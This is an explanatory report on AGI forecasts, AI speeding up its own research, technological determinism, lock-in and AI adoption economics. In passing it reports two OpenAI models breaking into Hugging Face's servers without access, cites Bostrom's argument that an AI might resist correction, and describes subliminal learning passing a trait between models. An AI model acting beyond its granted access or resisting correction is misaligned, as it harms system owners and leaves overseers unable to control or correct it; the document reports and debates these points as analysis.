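The July break-in does not show that the models had hidden aims, since they may have been trying too hard at the test. It also warned developers while the damage was still limited. Many alignment researchers hope to use such failures to improve their methods before systems become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on a weak system may fail on one clever enough to deceive its testers, and that nobody would get a second attempt. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to much stronger ones, which nobody can test directly before building a stronger system.

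### Abundance

The capability argument also has a hopeful version, in which people keep control, the benefits spread, and ability to pay matters less. If AGI cut the cost of building the crop adviser from $500 million to $500,000, a small charity could pay for it. Companies would still neglect smallholders with no money, but this would do the smallholders far less harm.

Hassabis has medicine in mind. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* reports that Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of DeepMind's work on proteins, aims to create technology that cures "hundreds of diseases". This hope depends on AGI cutting the cost of physical work, such as patient trials and manufacturing, as well as the cost of thinking, and on whoever controls the system letting others use it.

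The prospect of AGI also gives some people a reason to hurry that is unrelated to profit. Mironov compares AGI in 3 years, with a 20% chance of killing everyone, with AGI in 15 years, with a 5% chance. In both cases, if people survive, AGI has a 20% chance of curing all illness, including ageing. A 75-year-old who has a 30% chance of reaching 90, and who cares only about living long enough for the cure, does better with the fast route. It offers about a 16% chance (80% × 20%), ignoring the chance of dying in the first three years, while the slow route offers under 6% (30% × 95% × 20%). A 30-year-old will almost certainly live another 15 years and does better by waiting, but whoever sets the pace of development decides for both.

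### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism that researchers can best measure today, and their results differ.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a safety report on Argon that found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. A Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the details. DeepMind surveyed 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes that staff handed entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still worked on the other 88%, chose the research directions and designed the experiments. DeepMind also tracks its models on an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference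 was not statistically significant. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis in August, seemed to say the opposite in a Financial Times interview of 29 November. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he credited advances in recursive self-improvement for the Gemini 4 models' faster releases and better performance. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the effect. Xataka adds that he attributed much of the improvement to decisions made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change.

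Both accounts can be true, because AI can improve AI without much changing the overall pace. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%. This cut total training time by about 1%, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. Each statement also suited the company. A low risk rating makes stricter safeguards less urgent, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking to investors who had recently cut Alphabet's value by about half a trillion dollars in a day over its spending plans. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements, although "not significant" does not rule out a real speed-up of 30%, the figure the two monthly rates imply.

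The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. METR's overall judgement allows for a wider range than that interval. It says a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.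 DeepMind's 30% is at the bottom of that range.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but a gain that large could still slightly less than double the pace of research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend five thinking and writing code and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes their own work 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 5.4 weeks. Even an instantaneous AI could only double the pace. To go much faster, the AI would have to choose better experiments, so that the team needed fewer of them.

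The estimate of 12 is doubtful. In February, METR reported that its experiment on software developers no longer gave a reliable result, partly because many developers would not take part if they had to work without AI. In May, METR said an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Counting code has similar problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's figure that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He infers that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if each line is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

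AI's contribution is also hard to separate from other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so it is less informative about messy work such as running a company.

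Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before METR published its report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by a meaningful amount, but outsiders have to take much of the case for a doubling on trust.

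### Forecasts of AGI

Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts mainly because of METR's report. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which matches Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They estimate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

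They forecast two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without the AI, even if the company could otherwise hire the best researchers in the world. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar than AGI. The table gives the date for the superhuman researcher under each method. Research taste means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

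| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
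| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if its runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Considering everything, all the forecasters think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

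The methods agree partly because several of them use the same few measurements from one company. If Anthropic's benchmark scores or staff surveys exaggerate progress, several of these dates are too early. The forecasts have also changed. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's own prediction was around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for when AI could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

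The group's August model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer for November, and Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but these revisions are large enough that their direction deserves more trust than the exact month forecast.

Others have shifted in the same direction. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. In later remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he says AI research at Anthropic could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI in 2026 expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months. They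 know more than outsiders, but their work may also make them more inclined to believe this.

An AI that replaced AI researchers would not necessarily be AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize real-world experience, so they could accept an automated researcher in 2027 and still expect the rest of the economy to change slowly. Forecasts of AI capability can also draw on commercial data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried using AI companies' revenue to predict when AI would be able to replace programmers.

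### O'Sullivan's objection

In "The Politics of Superintelligence" (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, rejects the framing of the issue. He argues that talk of superintelligence is a political act presented as a prediction, and that it makes one future look inevitable and casts the companies as the only ones qualified to manage it. He says it also draws attention away from the harm AI already does, for instance to badly paid workers, and from the question of who should own the technology.

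Recent events give him some support. METR's findings about Anthropic appeared while the company was preparing a share offering that could be the biggest ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. News that a company's products are improving at twice the old rate, partly because they help improve themselves, is unlikely to put off investors. In an interview reported in Mathur's (2026) *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Kavukcuoglu calls being at the frontier "priority zero", and Alphabet has to persuade its shareholders that this priority is worth about $205 billion in 2026.

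The reply is that a claim can be useful to a company and still be true. Good had no AI company to promote in 1965, and METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models. Many people who warn about superintelligence also want measures that would cost the industry a lot of money. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. A company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to sponsor that message. The reply is weaker for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called on 12 September for the industry to slow the pace of improvement. A slowdown might reduce Anthropic's sales, but it might also help the company stay among the leaders.

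O'Sullivan's objection does little to show that AI cannot speed up its own development, a question for measurements such as METR's and DeepMind's. It is much stronger against the idea that such a speedup would justify putting the companies in charge. Someone could accept every date in the AI Futures Project's table and still conclude that a public body, not Anthropic, should decide which parts of METR's evidence people may read.

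## The case that profit and capability are one process

Some people think it is a mistake to ask whether profit or capability will decide how AI is used, because companies are developing AGI to make money. Investors pay for chips and researchers, the researchers build a better model, and revenue from that model persuades investors to fund the next one. If this continues until a model can do nearly all cognitive work, the profit motive will explain why companies built AGI, and the model's capability may still explain what happens afterwards.

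Anthropic's sales fit this description. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter. Customers often switch to the newest model by default, so the figure doesn't prove that they would have left if Anthropic had released nothing new. But they had alternatives, since Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

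Anthropic's description of its market to investors also comes close to a definition of AGI. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the company's October 2026 share prospectus implied a potential market of about $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. Only a system that could do most of that work could earn anything like that sum. Other investors are funding recursive self-improvement directly. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* mentions the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs".

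### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, go much further. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. In their view, a developer can choose only whether to build AI that replaces workers or wait for somebody else to build it, not whether AI will assist workers instead.

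Barnett and colleagues base their case partly on how often inventors reach the same idea at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had never met also developed in similar ways. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found that the Aztecs, like them, had irrigated farms, cities laid out on a grid, money and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that people find it soon after it becomes possible. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

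They then consider technologies that people held back or tried to. Nuclear power stalled in the United States, they say, because coal, gas and dams could do the same job for a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it, which is harder for them to explain. They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that nobody can stop a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

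They think AI that replaces workers is such a technology because it does not need a person for each job. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, but a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once.

The essay ends with a job advertisement inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". The argument that resistance is pointless suits a company recruiting for a project that many candidates might find objectionable. But recruiting does not contradict the argument, because someone can be sure that a thing will happen and still want it to happen sooner, or want to own the company that profits from it.

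Barnett and colleagues also say that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance and medical cures. They give that claim only a few sentences, and it does not follow from automation being inevitable. Earlier in 2025, Barnett guessed there was about a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. He and his co-founders expect investments, charity and government support to keep people prosperous. So even if they are right that automation is coming, who gains from it would still depend on decisions about tax and ownership.

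### How competition could fix the outcome

Simultaneous invention shows that an idea was ready, but it doesn't explain why whole societies would have to adopt it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's work, but Dafoe looked for a version worth defending.

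Dafoe called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Groups compete in war and trade, and those that decline a useful technology tend to lose to those that adopt it. The losers either disappear or copy the winners, so eventually nearly everyone has the technology. As with natural selection, this process needs no plan, and perhaps nobody wanted the result.

A developer that refused to use AI in its research could quickly lose its lead over freely downloadable models. METR found that Anthropic's models have lately improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused the whole gain, a developer that started level with Anthropic but went back to the old pace would be four months behind after about eight and a half months. Freely downloadable models are already about four months behind the best closed ones, so the developer's customers could then get an equally good model for little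 more than the cost of running it.

Dafoe did not think the mechanism always holds. In his account it depends most on scale. Over centuries and across whole societies, competition leaves little room for choice, but historians who study one company or one decade are often right to find that particular people made the difference. The mechanism also requires that the technology give a large advantage soon, which is why cloning is an exception, and that the rivals be in contact. Luke Drago, one of Mechanize's critics, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Further east, the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Drago takes this as proof that societies choose their technologies. It also fits Dafoe's mechanism, because none of their neighbours had carts either, so no society lost a war for lack of them.

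Losing must also have consequences. In *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger keller gives the example of the Amish, who have kept their way of life "despite all the pressures and incentives of the modern world". In the feudal era, keller argues, a stronger neighbour would have conquered a society so much less efficient, but today their country's army protects the Amish. Finally, the rivals must be unable to make an agreement that holds, since a ban that everyone obeyed would remove the penalty for going without.

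Most of these conditions seem to hold for frontier developers. The developers are in close contact, a better model quickly brings in revenue, and no agreement binds them. The conditions hold less well for countries, which can tax or protect a company that is falling behind.

Competition spreads whatever helps a group to win, whether or not it is good for people. Farming displaced foraging across much of the world, although skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. Similarly, an AI developer can neglect tuberculosis without losing customers, but it will lose them if its models write poor software.

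### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic is a useful test of Dafoe's mechanism because its leaders say publicly that the technology they are building could be catastrophic. If competition forces the pace, we would expect the company to build it quickly anyway.

In a review of Anthropic's prospectus on his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic had already used the phrase in its essay *When AI builds itself* for a future stage when AI agents can build and train models themselves. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the essay's prediction that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement".

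The passages of the filing that journalists have quoted are more cautious. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote in a draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. In the public version, Yeni Şafak reports, it warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits.

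The quoted passages that mention AI speeding up AI research present it as a danger. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning that Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research may push capabilities ahead of safety work. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that each model could pass its flaws to the next, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

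Companies going public list almost anything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of strategy. They do confirm that Anthropic already uses AI to speed up its research and thinks it must keep releasing better models. The claim that Anthropic must close the loop to survive is Mowshowitz's paraphrase and deserves less weight.

Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence than its wording. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, but Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that the company has since released Opus 5.5, seeking to keep pace with OpenAI after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Dafoe's mechanism predicts this, and Anthropic could hardly have waited long after promising at least $417 billion for chips and servers.

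Anthropic's motive need not be profit. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they started it largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Someone who thinks AGI is coming anyway might reasonably want a careful company at the frontier, and that company would still need revenue to stay there. A careful developer and a greedy one would then release models at much the same pace. This supports the idea that profit and capability are one process. But the belief that AGI is coming anyway could be self-fulfilling if every developer races because it is sure the others will.

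### Drago's reply

In *Technocalvinism* (October 2025), Drago compares the Mechanize essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. He thinks Mechanize's founders appeal to inevitability to excuse themselves from blame. Drago has a stake too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI models that each serve one person.

Some of his examples are technologies that disappeared or arrived very late. Engineers only recently learned how to reproduce the durable concrete that the Romans stopped making nearly two thousand years ago. Greeks of the second century BC built a geared computer for tracking the sky, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the knowledge eventually came back, but a theory that allows delays of a thousand years is of little use for predicting the next twenty.

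Drago also gives examples of technologies that people deliberately brought forward. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. The United States reached the Moon because it wanted to beat the Soviet Union. His best example is the AI industry itself. Google published the design behind today's language models, which helped its competitors, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. If he is right, the search for profit did not start the process that may lead to AGI. Profit soon became the main motive, though, because OpenAI needed more money for computing than donors would give and turned to investors.

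Drago's complaint that the Mechanize theory is unfalsifiable is partly fair. If a technology arrives, the theory's supporters can always say that the technology's advantage must have been decisive, and if it doesn't, that the advantage must have been small. The theory can be tested only if they name the decisive technologies in advance. Barnett and colleagues name full automation but don't give a date.

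Both sides think people can steer away from a technology when a good substitute exists. For example, solar power could replace coal because it produces the same electricity. The dispute is largely about whether AI that helps workers is a good enough substitute for AI that replaces them.

A hypothetical insurer pays a reviewer $40 an hour to check ten claims, or $4 a claim. The AI costs 50 cents a claim, a wrong decision costs $500, and the reviewer catches nine out of ten errors. The table shows the full cost per claim, including the average cost of mistakes.

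| | AI makes an error in 1 claim in 100 | AI makes an error in 1 claim in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $5.50 | $1.00 |
| AI with a human reviewer | $5.00 | $4.55 |

While the AI is unreliable, the insurer does better to keep the reviewer. Once the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the reviewer costs far more than the mistakes do. Cheaper AI would not make the assisted version competitive, because the insurer would still pay the $4 wage. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view wherever AI can become that reliable.

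Drago accepts that assistance may not stay competitive in every task. He hopes that people will supply knowledge that general models lack, and that narrow systems will excel in particular fields, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does at predicting protein shapes. He also expects workers to pay for tools that keep them employable, which would let the companies that make those tools improve faster. Drago admits that this market would shrink if workers' purchasing power collapsed, and concludes that people must develop these tools before mass automation.

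### Lock-in

Drago's urgency would make little sense if every route led to the same end point. The blogger keller believes that technology strongly shapes society but still thinks the route matters. Britain's colonies were almost certain to become independent, because a small country could not run a distant empire forever. But Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while in India independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Economists call it path dependence when early events shape later outcomes even after the reasons for those events have gone.

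Prices alone can produce this kind of lock-in. Suppose software that replaces staff costs $100 a licence and gets 10% cheaper each time total sales double, while software that assists staff costs $120 but gets 20% cheaper with each doubling. Companies buy the cheaper product, so only its price falls. After five doublings it costs $59, while the assistive software still costs $120, though it would have cost $39 after as many doublings. If the assistive software had already sold a million licences, a subsidy of about $7 million at the start would have made it the cheaper choice. After the five doublings, the subsidy would have to be about $136 million, even if the replacement software's price stopped falling. An investor who expected to keep enough of the savings would pay that, so the lock-in lasts only when nobody can recover the cost of switching.

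AGI could preserve early choices, including the aims of the systems themselves, more firmly than companies that employ people, which change direction as their staff retire, argue or lose interest. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that digital systems could store a set of values exactly, use many copies to correct errors, and pursue those values for millions of years or longer. They argue that this would be technically possible, not that anyone will do it. Bostrom argued that an AI might resist correction even without being ordered to, because almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody changes it.

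Ownership might persist because an owner with AGI would depend less on the workers, lenders and customers who can now put pressure on a company. Mowshowitz expects the special share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of ordinary votes to last well beyond the date when the company expects AI to transform the world. Tax and property laws could also persist, because the people who gained from the laws in force when AGI arrived would have better means to defend them. Good rules could be locked in too, which is an argument for settling taxes and public oversight early.

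Short-run commercial incentives would then shape how AI is used in the long run, even if nobody planned it. A developer trains a model to please the customers who pay most, and that model helps design its successor. The developer spends its profits on data centres and, as their owner, negotiates the rules for AI. A smallholder who couldn't pay for a crop adviser in 2026 might have just as little say in what a superintelligence does in 2040.

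Each part of this argument could turn out to be wrong. If a government reached AGI first with a project that sold nothing, seeking profit would not have been necessary. If a leading developer left the race and still prospered for years while its rivals continued, competition would leave companies more choice than Dafoe's mechanism allows. If countries left a technology alone for decades despite knowing it offered them a large, quick advantage, the Mechanize rule would fail.

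Researchers can already test whether one model inherits another's aims by training a harmless quirk into the first, using it to help train the second, and checking whether the quirk survives. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect disappeared when the two models started from different base models, which suggests that a developer could interrupt the inheritance. If developers can reliably find and remove inherited traits, the lock-in of aims is a much smaller worry.

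The claim that AGI would lock in its owners' power would be wrong if governments could still take that power away. Governments have taken power from companies before. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of American oil, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. The company obeyed because it needed the courts to enforce its contracts and the police to protect its refineries, but an owner of AGI might not need either.

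## Who uses and pays for AI now, and how fast it spreads

The owner of an AGI could ignore courts, customers and staff only if the AGI could give its owner power without their help. So far, people have had to turn models into products, and customers have had to buy those products, learn to use them and reorganize their work around them. Those who think capability will outweigh profit expect better models to need less and less of this help. Others expect the need to last for decades, which would give customers and governments time to influence what AI does.

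### From a method to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will take decades to spread. They compare AI's importance to that of electricity and the internet, and call it "normal" because they expect it to spread in stages, with a limit on its speed at each. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some of what slows it down.

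| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation, which turns the method into a product | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | Products that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
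| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

By playing against itself, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned within hours to beat every human chess player. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their progress took over two decades because companies couldn't put unsafe cars on millions of roads to collect data. Narayanan and Kapoor think most important work is more like driving, because mistakes can have serious consequences and much of what staff know is unwritten, so AI has to learn each trade slowly and sometimes each company separately.

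Even a good product can take a long time to produce gains. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Similarly, an AI system that designed a tuberculosis drug in an afternoon would have finished only the first stage of getting it to patients.

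Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, or what a system can do, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model might be able to run an electricity grid but have no access to one. Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment to make it behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising indefinitely but think people can withhold power from AI systems. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard.

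If they are right, the owner of an AGI will still need hospitals, banks and ministries to give it access, and can expect them to bargain over the terms. But in July two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers without being given access, which complicates this view.

### Objections and revisions

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think few tasks are like chess, where speed lets computers far outperform people. They made the testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought people close to the limit of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed the point because they were comparing AI with people who have good tools,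 including AI.

That answer makes the prediction safer but less informative, because a person "with tools" keeps up by definition even if the AI does nearly all the work and the person signs the result. In chess, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years, until engines became so good that the human partner added nothing. The Riemann proof suggests that research mathematics may be moving the same way. If so, slow calculation was not the only human limit.

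In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and that it is unclear where they would move if machines replaced brains too. Narayanan expects most future jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping control of it. That is plausible as long as people are better at those jobs than another AI would be, which is in dispute.

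In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk asks about companies built around AI from the start. An old insurer may take 20 years to reorganise, but a new one doesn't have to wait for the old one to change. Dafoe's argument about competition applies here, since a slow company delays a technology only until a faster one takes its customers. The argument applies much less to courts and public hospitals, which rarely lose users to start-ups.

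The last objection is that a developer using AI to improve AI has no outside customers to wait for. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) cites a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities that a technology's ability to improve itself does not by itself make it spread. Narayanan and Kapoor used to say much the same, writing in 2025 that their argument held even if AI began to improve itself, because the main obstacles lay outside the system.

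They have since become more careful. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred, though he still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Their first tests gave AI agents open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They think AI is advancing much faster on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones.

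Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who use obstacles as an excuse to stop thinking. If trials are holding up new medicines, they say, the next step is to find out whether trials could safely be faster.

### Who pays

Anthropic's share prospectus has the most detailed financial figures. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. No earlier general-purpose technology sold like that, which is hard to reconcile with predictions of slow adoption. But quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to rent computing power at short notice. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion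 in 2024.

According to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%. Revenue for those months was $33.24 billion, so the five paid about $8.3 billion. Many customers have no long-term contract and can stop buying at any time. Some of the largest may be software companies that build Claude into their own products, in which case Claude has far more users than Anthropic has customers.

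Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* adds that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year before, and around 250 spent at least $10 million. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports the company's figure for growth among existing customers, who now spend about $900 for every $100 they spent a year ago. This suggests that companies that find a use for AI go on to find many more.

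AI companies may be running out of customers who are easy to win. The corporate-card company Ramp tracks what its business customers pay for, and Big Technology reports that 55.9% of them paid for AI in September 2026. Their spending on tokens, the word fragments that AI developers bill by, did not grow in August or September. Ramp's customers are probably keener to adopt new software than most businesses. *The pause before the gale*, from Faster, Please!, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that only about 10% of firms used AI regularly in late 2025. The two figures are nearly a year apart, and a firm can pay for a subscription that its staff hardly use.

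Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* examines whether demand for Anthropic's coding tools is nearing saturation. The company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. Its amended filing lists about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing.

### What the buyers get

Surveys of companies' returns from AI are much less encouraging than the sales figures. The claim that 95% of businesses get no return, which Acemoglu repeated, probably comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by a project at MIT. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of about 300 public AI projects. Success meant a measurable effect on profit soon after a trial, so a project that saved staff time or paid off in its second year could count as a failure.

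*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In 2026 the research firm Gartner found that 13% of chief information officers thought their organisations had gained significant value from AI, according to Big Technology. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says American businesses outside the technology industry have had no financial payoff from AI.

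The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* draws on interviews with organisations that help firms adopt AI. These organisations named uncertainty about the return as a significant barrier to adoption, and said managers often struggle to see how AI would help with their actual problems.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among the least experienced. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official records. Those who used AI saved about 3% of their work time, and any effect on pay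 or hours was too small to detect.

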